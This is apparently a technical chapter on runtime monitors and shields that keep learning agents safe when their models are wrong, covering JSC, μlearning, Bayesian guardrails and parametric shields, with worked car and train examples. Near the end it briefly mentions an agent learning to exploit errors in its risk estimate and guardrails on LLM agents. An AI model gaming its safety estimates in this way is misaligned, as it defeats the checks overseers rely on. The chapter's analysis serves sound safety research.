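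Noise can also hide a slow change. In an example from Mitsch and Platzer, one aircraft measures another's speed, which the model assumes is constant. If each reading can be off by 0.1, two readings of the same speed can differ by 0.2, so a monitor that compares only consecutive readings must accept differences up to 0.2. Readings of 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 therefore pass. Their improved monitor tracks the range of speeds consistent with all readings so far. The first reading allows 0.40 to 0.60 and the second 0.55 to 0.75, so the speed must be between 0.55 and 0.60. The third allows 0.70 to 0.90, so no constant speed fits all three readings and the monitor raises an alarm. This still assumes that the sensor's error never exceeds its stated bound.

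### Conformance testing

A designer who guesses these tolerances may get them wrong. Conformance testing sets them using recordings of the real system. Before the agent starts to learn, engineers record the system in operation and check whether the model can reproduce each recording. If it cannot, they widen the tolerances until the model covers every recording, then prove safety again and compute a new constraint.

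A car model from Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, shows where the widening could go. The car's real acceleration is the chosen value plus a disturbance, which can take any value up to a bound $d_{\max}$. In the notation used for the stop-sign car, acceleration is allowed only if

$$m-x>v\varepsilon+\tfrac12(A+d_{\max})\varepsilon^2+\frac{\big(v+(A+d_{\max})\varepsilon\big)^2}{2(b-d_{\max})}.$$

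If the recordings show braking as weak as 4 m/s² where the model has 6, the bound must be at least 2 m/s². At 10 m/s the car then needs 23.5 metres, which is safe for the real car. Weak brakes alone would require only 20.4 metres, but a single disturbance term also makes the engine stronger in the worst case. Separate terms for engine and brakes would avoid the extra distance.

Widening a model can only make the constraint stricter, so it cannot introduce a new danger. But the widened model covers only what the engineers recorded. If they tested on dry roads, it may still be wrong on wet ones. Even in the same conditions, after 99 comparable stops there is a 1 in 100 chance that the next one has weaker braking than all of them. A model monitor is therefore still useful after conformance testing, and any transitions it flags can go into the next set of recordings. Mitsch and Platzer likewise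 take frequent violations as a sign that the model needs revision.

### Justified Speculative Control

None of this settles what a learning agent should do in the moment after an alarm. ModelPlex switches to the fallback action. Fulton and Platzer propose the opposite in a method called Justified Speculative Control (JSC), which lifts the action constraint whenever the last transition contradicts the model. It works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and runs as follows:

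1. Set both the previous and the current state to the starting state, and the last action to "do nothing".
2. Stop if the current state ends the task.
3. Apply the model monitor to the previous state, the last action and the current state. On the first pass it returns true, because nothing has changed.
4. If it returns true, let the learner choose among the actions that the controller monitor allows.
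5. If it returns false, let the learner choose among all actions.
6. Store the current state as the previous one, carry out the action and observe the new state.
7. Update the learner with this transition and go back to step 2.

The printed listing never updates the last action, but the formal definition that follows it does, and the method makes sense only that way.

The safety theorem assumes a valid proof that the modelled controller is safe and an accurate model. The model is accurate if, whenever the controller monitor allows an action in some state, the real next state is one that the model's equations can produce. Under these assumptions, the agent never reaches an unsafe state, even while it explores at random.

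Under the accuracy premise, a monitor without false alarms always returns true, so step 5 never runs. The theorem therefore does not support lifting the constraint. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer describe this part as a best-effort attempt and note that safety guarantees hold only if model deviations are bounded.

A false alarm can be more dangerous in JSC than in ModelPlex. A noisy speed reading makes the car brake unnecessarily in ModelPlex, but in JSC it removes the constraint, so the car may accelerate towards the sign even though the model is accurate. Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that some monitors produce false alarms, so the noise tolerances described above are even more important in JSC.

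### Free choice or fallback

The argument for lifting the constraint is that the agent can no longer rely on a refuted model to identify safe actions. In a talk on the method, Fulton and Platzer give the example of a car that can brake, accelerate or turn and meets an obstacle missing from its model. The action that should have been safe according to the model leads to a crash. If the agent can choose only actions that are safe according to the model, it may be unable to avoid the obstacle.

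JSC probably would not help in this example. An obstacle does not change the car's motion until the car hits it, so a monitor that compares position and speed would keep returning true, and the constraint would stay in place until the collision. For JSC to help, the monitored variables would have to include the obstacle's position.

The case for letting the agent choose freely is stronger when the brakes fail completely. If the fallback is full braking, holding it guarantees that the car passes the sign, while an agent with a free choice might steer onto an empty verge. But the agent must have learned to do so. During training its choice may be random, and a shielded agent has had little practice in emergencies because the shield has kept it out of them.

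The fallback usually remains the best action when the model is wrong about the size of an action's effect but right about its direction. In the example of the car with weak brakes, the model has the wrong braking strength, but braking still slows the car. When the alarm is raised, the car is moving at 9 m/s and is 5.15 metres from the sign. If it keeps braking, it crosses the line at 6.3 m/s. If the learner is left free to choose and accelerates for one interval before braking, the car crosses at almost 10 m/s.

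The fallback has no general guarantee either. In VeriPhy, by Bohrer and colleagues, the program leaves its control loop when the model monitor's check fails and runs whatever emergency code the user has written, because no proof applies any more. Even so, keeping to the fallback seems the better default for an agent that is still learning. Letting the agent choose its own actions makes sense if the mismatch affects the fallback itself and the agent has practised alternatives, perhaps in a simulator. A monitor that returns only true or false does not show whether the mismatch affects the fallback.

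### The cruise-control experiments

Fulton and Platzer tested JSC in a simple simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another and must not hit it. The state is the distance between the cars and their relative speed. The follower can brake, accelerate or keep its relative speed. It learns by Q-learning, which stores a table of estimated future rewards for every combination of state and action.

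They trained agents with and without JSC for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps. They then ran each learned policy from every starting state in which a crash was avoidable, 12,848 in total. A run could end in a crash, in the follower losing the lead car, or in steady following. In one experiment the simulation matched the model. In another, an error moved the follower 2 units closer to the lead car with a probability of 5%. The results after 100,000 training steps were:

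| Simulation | Agent | Crash | Falls behind | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | JSC | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Q-learning alone | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| 5% position errors | JSC | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| 5% position errors | Q-learning alone | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The shorter training runs gave similar results. With an accurate model, JSC never crashed, while Q-learning alone crashed from about 10,500 starting states. With position errors, JSC crashed from 3 to 7 starting states, and Q-learning alone crashed from about 10,500 or slightly more.

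With an accurate model, JSC never crashed, as the theorem predicts, but it rarely learned to follow the lead car. It followed steadily from under 4% of the starting states and lost the lead car from about 96%. Q-learning alone followed steadily from only 0.6%, but it was a weak baseline, since it still crashed from more than four fifths of the starting states after 100,000 steps. JSC mostly replaced these crashes with falling behind. The paper's text reports significantly fewer cases of falling behind with JSC than with Q-learning alone, but its table shows more than five times as many.

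The experiment with position errors comes closer to testing a wrong model, but it does not show that lifting the constraint helped. To show that, Fulton and Platzer would have needed a third agent that kept the constraint or braked after each alarm. The errors were also brief and unrelated to the agent's actions, and the model was right the rest of the time, so a permanent fault such as weak brakes would be a harder test.

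A variant of JSC gives the learner some guidance after an alarm. Instead of a true-or-false answer, the monitor returns the distance between the observed state and what the model allows, and the agent earns more reward for making this distance smaller. The aim is to steer back to states where the model works and the proof applies again. Fulton and Platzer counted the starting states that led to a crash:

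| Probability of a position error | JSC | JSC steering back to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

The variant did slightly better at every error rate, but the paper reports no repeated runs, and counts as close as 41 and 34 could easily differ by chance. Fulton and Platzer's slides give 24 instead of 34 for the last entry, without explanation. The paper calls the experiments preliminary.

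Steering back could even be harmful when the error depends on the action. In the car with weak brakes, every half second of braking leaves the speed 1 m/s above the prediction, while acceleration matches the model. An agent rewarded for matching the model's predictions would learn to avoid the brakes. The simulated position errors could not reveal this problem because they were equally likely whatever the agent did.

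Fulton and colleagues later wrote that steering back seems to work well when errors are small and intermittent, but that it is not particularly principled. They would rather have the system find out why its prediction failed and build a corrected model. μlearning partly does this by discarding refuted models from a prepared set, whereas JSC does not change the model. If the car with weak brakes slows down once, far from the sign, JSC lifts the constraint for a single decision. As soon as the next transition fits the model, JSC again applies the stop-sign rule for brakes of 6 m/s².

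## Keeping several candidate models and discarding the refuted ones

A shield can use the result of an early braking test only if it has another model to switch to. In model update learning, or μlearning, the designer prepares several candidate models. Fulton and Platzer (2019) developed the method in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* for cases where nobody knows the right model in advance but one of the candidates may be accurate. Each candidate has its own safety proof, controller monitor and model monitor. The agent may take only those actions that every remaining candidate allows, and the algorithm permanently deletes any candidate whose model monitor rejects an observed transition.

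Let $M_i$ be the set of candidates left at step $i$, and let $\mathit{cm}_m$ and $\mathit{mm}_m$ be the controller monitor and model monitor of candidate $m$. The allowed actions and the next set of candidates are

$$A_i=\{a:\ \mathit{cm}_m(s_i,a)\ \text{for every } m\in M_i\},\qquad M_{i+1}=\{m\in M_i:\ \mathit{mm}_m(s_i,a_i,s_{i+1})\}.$$

Deleting a candidate leaves an action with fewer tests to pass, so it can add allowed actions in a given state but never remove any. The learning algorithm does not change, because μlearning only restricts which actions the algorithm can choose.

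### Three candidates for the brakes

Suppose the designer of the stop-sign car knows that $A=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$ but is unsure whether the brakes deliver 4, 5 or 6 m/s². The three candidates differ as follows for a car travelling at 10 m/s:

| Braking strength | Minimum distance for accelerating | Speed after braking for half a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 20.4 m | 8.0 m/s |
| 5 m/s² | 17.4 m | 7.5 m/s |
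| 6 m/s² | 15.3 m | 7.0 m/s |

At first the car may accelerate only if it is at least 20.4 metres from the sign. Accelerating provides no information about the brakes because all three models predict the same result. But if the car brakes for half a second when it is 60 metres from the sign and the sensors then show 7.5 m/s, the algorithm deletes the candidates with 4 and 6 m/s². From then on, a car doing 10 m/s may accelerate until it is 17.4 metres from the sign.

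If the sensors show 8 m/s instead, the algorithm deletes the other two candidates, and the limit stays at 20.4 metres. Deleting a candidate helps the agent only if that candidate was forbidding an action. The same car crossed the line at more than 6 m/s when its shield assumed brakes of 6 m/s². Under μlearning it stops in time, because the limit for weak brakes applied before anyone had tested the brakes.

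### Changing equations, controller and proof together

Writing and proving every candidate by hand would be slow, so Fulton and Platzer derive new candidates from existing ones. A verification-preserving model update takes a model and its safety proof and returns a changed model with a new proof. When the equations change, the controller's test for an action must change too. The update also edits the script that guides the theorem prover.

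One update adds the kind of disturbance used in conformance testing. In the stop-sign car example, it would replace $v'=a$ with $v'=a+d$, where $d$ is between $-d_{\max}$ and $d_{\max}$. The invariant would become $v^2\le2(b-d_{\max})(m-x)$, and the test for acceleration would become the stricter one given for conformance testing.

Another update makes a stationary obstacle move. If a robot has to avoid a fixed point $(x,y)$, for example, the update can add the equations $x'=-y$ and $y'=x$, which move the point around a circle. (The paper prints the second equation as $y'=-x$, which would give a hyperbola.) The proof then needs an extra step showing that the obstacle stays on its circle, which is true because $x^2+y^2$ changes at the rate $2x(-y)+2yx=0$. The controller has to keep the robot away from the whole circle.

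That can be very restrictive. An obstacle at $(3,4)$ moves on a circle of radius 5. A robot at $(0,-4)$ is 8.5 metres from the obstacle but only 1 metre from the circle, and the new controller uses the smaller distance.

The library contains five updates. The simplest replaces a symbol such as $b$ with a measured value. The most ambitious, Learn Linear Dynamics, needs no initial model. As Fulton and Platzer describe it, this update searches exhaustively for simple differential equations that fit recorded data, then derives a controller and a proof. Because the updates take computation, they expect designers to apply most of them before the agent starts.

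"Verification-preserving" refers only to the proof, which still depends on the new model's assumptions.

### Why the agent stays safe

The safety theorem requires one of the initial candidate models to be accurate, though nobody has to know which one. "Accurate" has the same meaning here as it does for Justified Speculative Control (JSC), the method that lifts the constraint after an alarm.

The proof goes step by step. If the accurate model is still in the set, the agent's next action has passed every remaining controller monitor, including that model's. The model's equations allow whatever happens next, so its safety proof covers the new state and its model monitor accepts the transition. The algorithm therefore keeps the model for the next step. The other candidates, even if badly wrong, can only block additional actions.

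The argument requires each monitor to accept every transition possible under its model. The paper's definition guarantees only the reverse, that the model can produce any transition the monitor accepts. In a system with one model, a monitor that is too strict causes a false alarm, but in μlearning it can delete the accurate candidate. Fulton and Platzer mention that their tool proves either an implication or an equivalence between monitor and model, and μlearning needs the equivalence.

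### Choosing actions that rule out models

A car that rarely brakes will keep all three candidates for a long time. The active version of μlearning therefore identifies actions for which the candidates predict different next states. With a fixed probability, called the elimination rate, it makes the agent take an action that will remove at least one candidate, provided such an action exists and every candidate allows it. The stop-sign car, for example, occasionally taps its brakes far from the sign, which lengthens the trip slightly.

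The convergence theorem says that the algorithm almost surely ends up with the accurate model alone, under one condition. For every wrong candidate, each state must offer an action that is safe under all candidates and separates the wrong candidate from the accurate one. If there are $k$ wrong candidates, each experiment removes at least one, and the elimination rate is $e$, the probability that any wrong candidate remains after $n$ steps is at most

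$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{j}e^j(1-e)^{n-j}.$$

With two wrong candidates and an elimination rate of 0.1, this is about 3% after 50 steps. The printed proof leaves out the binomial coefficients, but the sum tends to zero with or without them.

Meeting the condition in every state is hard. Even the stop-sign car fails it when standing still, since braking then has no effect under any of the models. Fulton and Platzer also give a counterexample showing that removing some candidate whenever possible is not enough. An agent sets a variable $x$ to 0 or 1, and $x$ then changes at a rate $F$. The three candidates are $F=0$, $F=5$ and $F=x$. The agent can choose only at time zero, because the clock never resets.

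Suppose $F=0$ is correct. If the agent sets $x$ to 1, the value stays at 1, which refutes both wrong models because they predict that it grows. If the agent sets $x$ to 0, the value stays at 0, which refutes $F=5$ but not $F=x$, since $F=x$ also gives a rate of zero there. The agent has then removed a candidate, as required, but it has used up its only choice and can never tell the remaining two models apart.

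This failure costs knowledge rather than safety. The accurate model is still in the set, and the agent still obeys it.

### 204 fewer crashes

Fulton and Platzer compared μlearning with JSC in a simulation of adaptive cruise control. An unknown factor $p$ multiplied the car's relative acceleration, so the same command could have a stronger or weaker effect than expected. The simulation drew a new $p$ for each episode and kept it constant for up to 100 steps. They built the candidate models by adding $p$ to the equations and then substituting concrete values for it.

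Over 1,000 training episodes, μlearning had no crashes and JSC had 204, about one for every five episodes. μlearning also collected much more reward. This test is harder than the earlier JSC experiments, where position errors were brief, because a wrong $p$ stays wrong for the whole episode.

The theorem predicts the absence of crashes when the true value is among the candidates, and the experiment was set up to meet this condition. The gain in reward is harder to explain. A shield that always assumed the worst value of $p$ should have avoided the crashes as well, without discarding any models. Comparing μlearning with such a shield would have shown how much the agent gained from discarding models, but the paper compares μlearning only with JSC.

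### When the premises fail

The most obvious problem arises when none of the candidate models is correct. Suppose the real brakes deliver 3.5 m/s² and the candidates are still 4, 5 and 6 m/s². At 10 m/s and 20.4 metres from the sign, all three models allow the car to accelerate, but it would then need 22.5 metres to stop, so it crosses the line at almost 4 m/s.

As soon as the car brakes, the measured speed contradicts all three models, and the algorithm deletes them. An action must pass the test of every remaining candidate, so when no candidates remain, every action passes. As written, the algorithm then lifts the constraint completely, as JSC does after an alarm. A designer would have to add a rule for this case, such as holding the brakes.

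A false model can also give a safe constraint. If the real brakes deliver 4.5 m/s², the limit for 4 m/s² still protects the car. But none of the three candidates predicts the right speed, so exact monitors reject them all the first time the car brakes, and the algorithm discards a constraint that was working. Fulton and Platzer suggest discretising an unknown parameter, but a real braking strength will almost never exactly match one of the chosen values. A single model that covers a range of strengths avoids this problem.

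Sensor noise can eliminate the accurate model. Suppose the brakes deliver 4 m/s² and each monitor tolerates speed errors of up to 0.2 m/s. After half a second of braking, the true speed is 8 m/s, but the sensor shows 7.7 m/s. Only the candidate with 5 m/s² fits this reading, so the accurate model is discarded. The car may then accelerate 17.4 metres from the line, and it crosses the line at almost 5 m/s. This mistake is permanent in μlearning, whereas a false alarm in JSC affects only one decision.

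A wider tolerance lowers the risk of discarding the accurate model but slows the elimination of wrong ones. If the monitors accepted errors of up to 0.5 m/s, a reading of 8 m/s would fit both the 4 m/s² and 5 m/s² braking models. The car could brake for longer to separate them, since their predictions are 1 m/s apart after a full second, instead of 0.5 m/s.

Permanent deletion also assumes that the world stays the same. If the car is empty today and fully loaded tomorrow, the algorithm may use today's measurements to delete the model that is right tomorrow. Fulton and Platzer address a similar problem in a simulation where a car first crosses an intersection and then has to avoid a pedestrian. Their algorithm restores all the candidates between the two tasks. This is safe only if every state in which one task can end is a safe starting state for the next. For example, when the stop-sign car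 is travelling at 10 m/s and is 10 metres from the sign, it can stop if the brakes deliver 6 m/s² but not if they deliver 4 m/s², so restoring the model with weaker brakes at that moment would be too late.

Finally, the candidates may disagree so much that no action is safe under all of them, which leaves the set of allowed actions empty. Suppose a car is too close to a pedestrian to stop. If one model predicts that the pedestrian will step left, the car must swerve right, but if another predicts a step to the right, the car must swerve left. Fulton and Platzer assume that this case does not occur. Their assumption holds for the stop-sign car because every candidate allows full braking.

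### Building a model when none fits

An agent that has run out of candidates could try to build a new one. Fulton and colleagues explored this with two systems, FOSSIL and FOSSIL+, on the Atari game Road Runner, in which the player collects bird seed while avoiding a car and a coyote. FOSSIL finds the dangerous objects by comparing the image with stored templates, then uses their positions to constrain the agent's actions. The policy still receives the whole image, so it can learn to collect seed even though the safety model does not include it.

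FOSSIL relies on assumptions about how each action moves the player, while FOSSIL+ receives only the list of actions and has to learn their effects. Fulton and colleagues found that FOSSIL+ produced far better constraints than those derived from prior assumptions. However, they call these experiments exploratory, and their plots compare cumulative reward, which is only indirect evidence of safety. No theorem covers the learned model. An agent that starts without knowing what its actions do has no basis for blocking any of them, so it needs other protection while it learns.

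Fulton and colleagues also used FOSSIL for the penalty experiment mentioned earlier. Agents that lost reward for every rejected action did not learn to avoid unsafe states by themselves, and they performed worse overall. Some researchers had suggested that such agents would eventually learn the constraint.

Penalizing actions that the current candidate models forbid can teach the policy to avoid actions that later become legal. While the weakest-brake model remains a candidate, the stop-sign car would lose reward for trying to accelerate at 19 metres. A braking test may later rule out that model and make the action legal, but by then the policy has learned to avoid it. A badly chosen penalty may also fail to outweigh the reward for taking a shorter, unsafe route, as *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* notes.

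### Weighting models instead of deleting them

A single odd reading should perhaps count against a model without ending its candidacy. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give each candidate a probability and update it with Bayes' rule. If $P(m)$ is the prior probability of model $m$ and $P_m(D)$ is the probability it assigns to the data $D$, its posterior probability is

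$$P(m\mid D)=\frac{P(m)\,P_m(D)}{\sum_{m'}P(m')\,P_{m'}(D)}.$$

Suppose the three braking strengths have equal priors and the speed sensor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s. The car brakes from exactly 10 m/s for half a second, and the sensor shows 7.7 m/s. The posteriors for 4, 5 and 6 m/s² are then 41%, 54% and 4%. In the example above, this reading led μlearning to delete the accurate candidate, 4 m/s². Here that candidate remains, and its probability rises to 84% if the car repeats the test and the sensor shows 8.1 m/s.

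The shield still has to turn these probabilities into a decision. Averaging the predicted harm over all models can be dangerous when the accurate model has a low probability. Suppose 4 m/s² is correct, but a run of unlucky readings has pushed its probability down to 3%. Accelerating at 18 metres is safe under the other two models, so the average risk is 3%, and a shield with a 5% limit lets the car pass the sign. Bengio and colleagues instead look for the most cautious model that is still plausible.

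Their simpler bound applies to independent observations from a fixed distribution. Let $h(m)$ be the probability of harm under model $m$, let $m^*$ be the accurate model, and let $\tilde m$ be the model with the largest product $P(m\mid D)\,h(m)$. With enough data, $m^*$ almost surely has the highest posterior of all. Then

$$P(m^*\mid D)\,h(\tilde m)\ \ge\ P(\tilde m\mid D)\,h(\tilde m)\ \ge\ P(m^*\mid D)\,h(m^*),$$

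and dividing by $P(m^*\mid D)$ shows that the real risk is at most $h(\tilde m)$. The result does not say how much data is enough. A learning agent's data do not meet its conditions anyway, because the agent's own changing policy decides what it observes.

The second bound drops the independence assumption. Sort the models by posterior probability, with the most probable first, and keep the $n$th model if

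$$P(m_n\mid D)\ \ge\ \alpha\sum_{k=1}^{n}P(m_k\mid D).$$

If $\alpha<\delta P(m^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the accurate model stays in this plausible set throughout the run. While it does, the real risk is at most the highest risk predicted by any model in the set. The guarantee holds because the inverse of the accurate model's posterior does not increase on average, so the probability that the posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$.

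In the stop-sign example each prior is one third, so a 95% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below 0.0167. With $\alpha=0.016$, the model that had fallen to 3% stays in the set, and the shield forbids the car from accelerating at 18 metres. With a million equally likely candidates, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.00000005, so nearly every model that the data had not decisively refuted would stay in the set and could still rule out actions.

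Bengio and colleagues saw this caution in a simulated game. In each of up to 25 rounds, an agent picks one of ten options and receives a reward, but any reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. There are 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the rewards. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with $\alpha$ close to 0 rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, explosions were common. Values in between did slightly better or slightly worse than averaging over the models. A 95% guarantee would require an $\alpha$ below 0.00005, at the cautious end of the scale.

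When the guardrail allowed a 10% risk of death per action, the agent died often even if the guardrail used the true hypothesis, since 25 actions at that risk carry a total risk of 93%.

### A prior that leaves out the truth

Both bounds require the accurate model to have a prior probability above zero. Bengio and colleagues use a fair coin to illustrate what can go wrong otherwise. If the only candidate models are two coins biased equally in opposite directions, the evidence for one over the other follows a random walk. The posterior never settles, and the probability it assigns to each wrong model repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 1.

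The same would happen if a car braked at 4.5 m/s² and the only candidates were 4 and 5 m/s². Each braking test is equally likely to favour either one. Eventually the posterior of the 4 m/s² candidate drops below any fixed threshold, and the shield allows acceleration at 17.4 metres when the car needs 18.7. Weighting protects an accurate model from noisy data only if the candidates include one.

Later work keeps the Bayesian framework and applies it to far more general systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that maintains a posterior over theories of the world and favours simple theories that fit the data. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop a safety argument for its central component, a neural network trained to approximate this posterior. A guardrail withholds an answer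 if giving it, rather than no answer, would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. They prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous behind this guardrail.

That guarantee is relative to the posterior, not the real world. It does not cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computation. The theorem still holds if the posterior misses a hazard, in which case the guardrail can miss it too.

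In practice the posterior would be an approximation, and in 2024 Bengio and colleagues listed the danger that an agent learns to exploit errors in the risk estimate. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) gives some evidence on imperfect predictions. It studied agents based on large language models, with guardrails that used a world model to predict the consequences of actions. Giving the predictions more influence did not steadily improve safety. Blocking actions based on the predictions sometimes helped, but the benefit varied between models and environments, and blocking could reduce the number of completed tasks.

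A cautious guardrail may also reject every action. In the exploding game this ended the episode, which is not an option for a moving car. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) let a trusted mentor take over, either a person or a policy known to be safe. Their agent weights a countable set of models and considers very large losses possible, although the real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it sees much more to lose than to gain in an unfamiliar situation. If the predicted value falls to −1 or below, the mentor chooses the next action.

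The mentor also takes over at random so that the agent can learn from it, with a probability of 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, almost all the time, and that it does not cause certain simple kinds of unprecedented event before a mentor has done so. Their theory uses an idealised prior that no computer can evaluate exactly, and it requires the true environment to be among the weighted models. The mentor only needs to know one safe action and does not have to recognise every dangerous one.

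## One safety proof for a range of parameters, narrowed by observation

No amount of data could help when the car braked at 4.5 m/s² and the candidates were 4 and 5 m/s². Feng and colleagues replace the list of candidates with a range whose bounds appear in the shield as symbols. Before the agent starts, the designer proves once that the shield is safe for every parameter value within those bounds. While the agent runs, measurements tighten the bounds, and the shield allows more actions without a new proof.

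### A train that does not do quite what it is told

Their example is a train that must stop before the end of its permitted track. The controller commands an acceleration $u$, but the train's actual acceleration is $a=\theta u+\varphi$. The factor $\theta$ could represent worn brakes or a heavy load, and $\varphi$ a steady push from the wind.

| Role | Quantities |
|---|---|
| Known | Strongest commands $A$ and $-B$, control interval $T$, end of the track $e$, noise level $\sigma$, current position $x$ and speed $v$ |
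| Unknown | $\theta>0$ and $\varphi$ |
| Bounded | $\underline\theta\le\theta\le\bar\theta$ and $\varphi\le\bar\varphi$ |
| Observed | $\omega=\theta u+\varphi-\eta$, the acceleration measured with a normally distributed error $\eta$ |

There is no lower bound on $\varphi$ because only a forward push is dangerous. For a command $u\ge0$, the highest possible acceleration is $a^+=\bar\theta u+\bar\varphi$, and the weakest possible full braking is $b^-=\underline\theta B-\bar\varphi$. The shield allows the command if

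$$x+vT+\tfrac12a^+T^2+\frac{(v+a^+T)^2}{2b^-}\le e.$$

This is the stop-sign rule with each exact value replaced by its worst case. The paper also uses this formula for braking commands, but it is not cautious enough for them. When $u$ is negative, the worst case is weak brakes, so $a^+$ should contain $\underline\theta$ instead of $\bar\theta$.

The rule also works for the stop-sign car with $A=2$, $B=6$ and $T=0.5$. Suppose the designer knows only that $\theta$ is between 0.6 and 1.2 and that $\varphi$ is at most 0.4 m/s². Then $b^-$ is 3.2 m/s², and a car doing 10 m/s may accelerate fully only if it is at least 25.7 metres from the sign. If the true values are $\theta=0.9$ and $\varphi=0.1$, 16.5 metres would be enough.

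### From noisy readings to a bound

The push $\varphi$ is easiest to measure while the car coasts. With $u=0$, the sensor shows $\omega=\varphi-\eta$, so $\varphi=\omega+\eta$. The error $\eta$ is unknown, but its distribution is known. Let $z_\varepsilon$ be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. Then

$$\mathbb P(\varphi>\omega+\sigma z_\varepsilon)=\mathbb P(\eta>\sigma z_\varepsilon)=\varepsilon,$$

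and $\omega+\sigma z_\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on $\varphi$ that holds with probability $1-\varepsilon$.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.2 m/s² and $\varepsilon$ is one in ten million, so $z_\varepsilon=5.20$. A single reading of 0.1 gives a bound of $0.1+1.04=1.14$. This is looser than the initial bound of 0.4, so the shield keeps 0.4.

Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. If the readings have weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1, the combined error has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{\sum\lambda_i^2}$, and the bound becomes

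$$\bar\varphi=\sum_i\lambda_i\omega_i+\sigma z_\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

With $n$ equal weights the square root is $1/\sqrt n$. If 25 readings average 0.1, the bound is $0.1+1.04/5=0.31$.

To estimate $\theta$, Feng and colleagues compare readings taken under two different commands. Subtracting one reading from the other removes $\varphi$:

$$\theta=\frac{\omega_j-\omega_i}{u_j-u_i}+\frac{\eta_j-\eta_i}{u_j-u_i}.$$

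Full acceleration and full braking differ by 8 m/s², so the noise shrinks by a factor of 8. If 25 such pairs average 0.9, $\theta$ lies within 0.037 of that average, between 0.863 and 0.937.

With the three new bounds, the minimum distance for accelerating at 10 m/s falls from 25.7 to 17.9 metres, close to the 16.5 metres the car really needs. The 75 readings take less than 40 seconds if the sensor delivers one per control interval. If the noise is normally distributed, increasing certainty by lowering $\varepsilon$ from one in a thousand to one in ten million widens the margins by only 68%.

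### The safety budget

Each new bound has a chance of being wrong, and these chances add up. The three bounds above are all correct with probability at least $1-3\times10^{-7}$. The designer therefore sets a safety budget, the total acceptable probability of failure, and the shield subtracts $\varepsilon$ from it for every statistical update. If the budget is $10^{-6}$, $7\times10^{-7}$ remains after these three bounds. The shield skips any update whose $\varepsilon$ exceeds the remaining budget.

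By the main theorem, if the agent starts in a state that satisfies the invariant and the initial bounds are correct, the probability that it ever reaches an unsafe state during the run is at most the budget. By contrast, the probabilistic shields described earlier apply their risk limit separately at each step, so small risks can accumulate. With this method, the agent can keep driving after the budget is used up because correct bounds remain correct, although they no longer improve.

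An agent that meets a new environment in every episode needs a new budget each time, so the risks add up across episodes. With a budget of one in ten million per episode, the theorem limits the probability of a crash during a million episodes to 10%.

Feng and colleagues let an inference policy allocate the budget by choosing $\varepsilon$ and the weights. This policy can be learned along with the driving policy. A bad inference policy wastes the budget, but the guarantee still holds as long as the policy obeys two restrictions.

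### No choosing and no reusing

The inference policy must choose a reading's weight without access to its value. Suppose it took 25 readings of $\varphi$, kept only the lowest and computed a bound from it with $\varepsilon=5\%$. The bound would be wrong if any of the 25 errors was large enough, which happens 72% of the time. To prevent this, the shield shows the agent which readings are available and where it took them, but not their values. The shield reveals the resulting bounds only after the policy has fixed the weights.

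The agent also must not reuse a reading in a later control cycle, because the reading has already influenced the agent's state. Suppose an error in a reading loosened the shield and the car sped up. A policy that reused old readings whenever the car was going fast would then mostly select readings with such errors, even without looking at their values. Within one control cycle, a reading can safely contribute to several bounds, since its value cannot yet have affected which readings the agent selects.

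### When the current state stops counting as safe

The train's invariant is that it can stop in time with the weakest possible brakes:

$$b^->0\quad\wedge\quad x+\frac{v^2}{2b^-}\le e.$$

A higher $\underline\theta$ or a lower $\bar\varphi$ can only increase $b^-$, so a state that satisfied the invariant before an update still satisfies it afterwards. Feng and colleagues require the designer of every shield to prove this property, called monotonicity, and to prove that the shield always allows at least one action in states that satisfy the invariant. Without monotonicity, an update could leave the agent in a state that no longer satisfies the invariant, with no action that the proof covers.

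This could easily happen to a shield that used the best estimate of the braking strength instead of a lower bound. Suppose the estimate is 5 m/s² and the stop-sign car, with its usual $A=2$, accelerates from 10 m/s at 18 metres, which the shield allows. Half a second later, the car is doing 11 m/s with 12.75 metres left, and new data lower the estimate to 4 m/s². Under the new estimate, the car needs 15.1 metres to stop, so no action is safe.

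*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem, in which the equations of motion are known but the safety specification changes as a robot discovers obstacles. The robot sees only a square region around itself. Before it starts, a computer calculates a separate shield for each grid cell that might contain an obstacle. As the robot drives, the computer keeps only the actions that all relevant shields allow, then repeatedly removes states from which no allowed action remains.

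Each combined shield treats everything outside the visible square as unsafe, so it can keep the robot inside the square forever. After the robot moves, however, an obstacle may come into view where the robot needs room to turn, and the new shield may then not cover the robot's current state. If so, the robot follows the old shield until the new one covers its state. Corsi and colleagues prove that, if the obstacles do not move, this rule keeps the robot safe and always leaves it at least one allowed action.

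The old shield is still safe because the new information concerns places the shield never lets the robot enter. When the car's braking estimate falls, however, its old shield is no longer safe, because it assumes stronger braking than the car has. A parameter that affects every state therefore needs a rule like monotonicity to prevent this problem.

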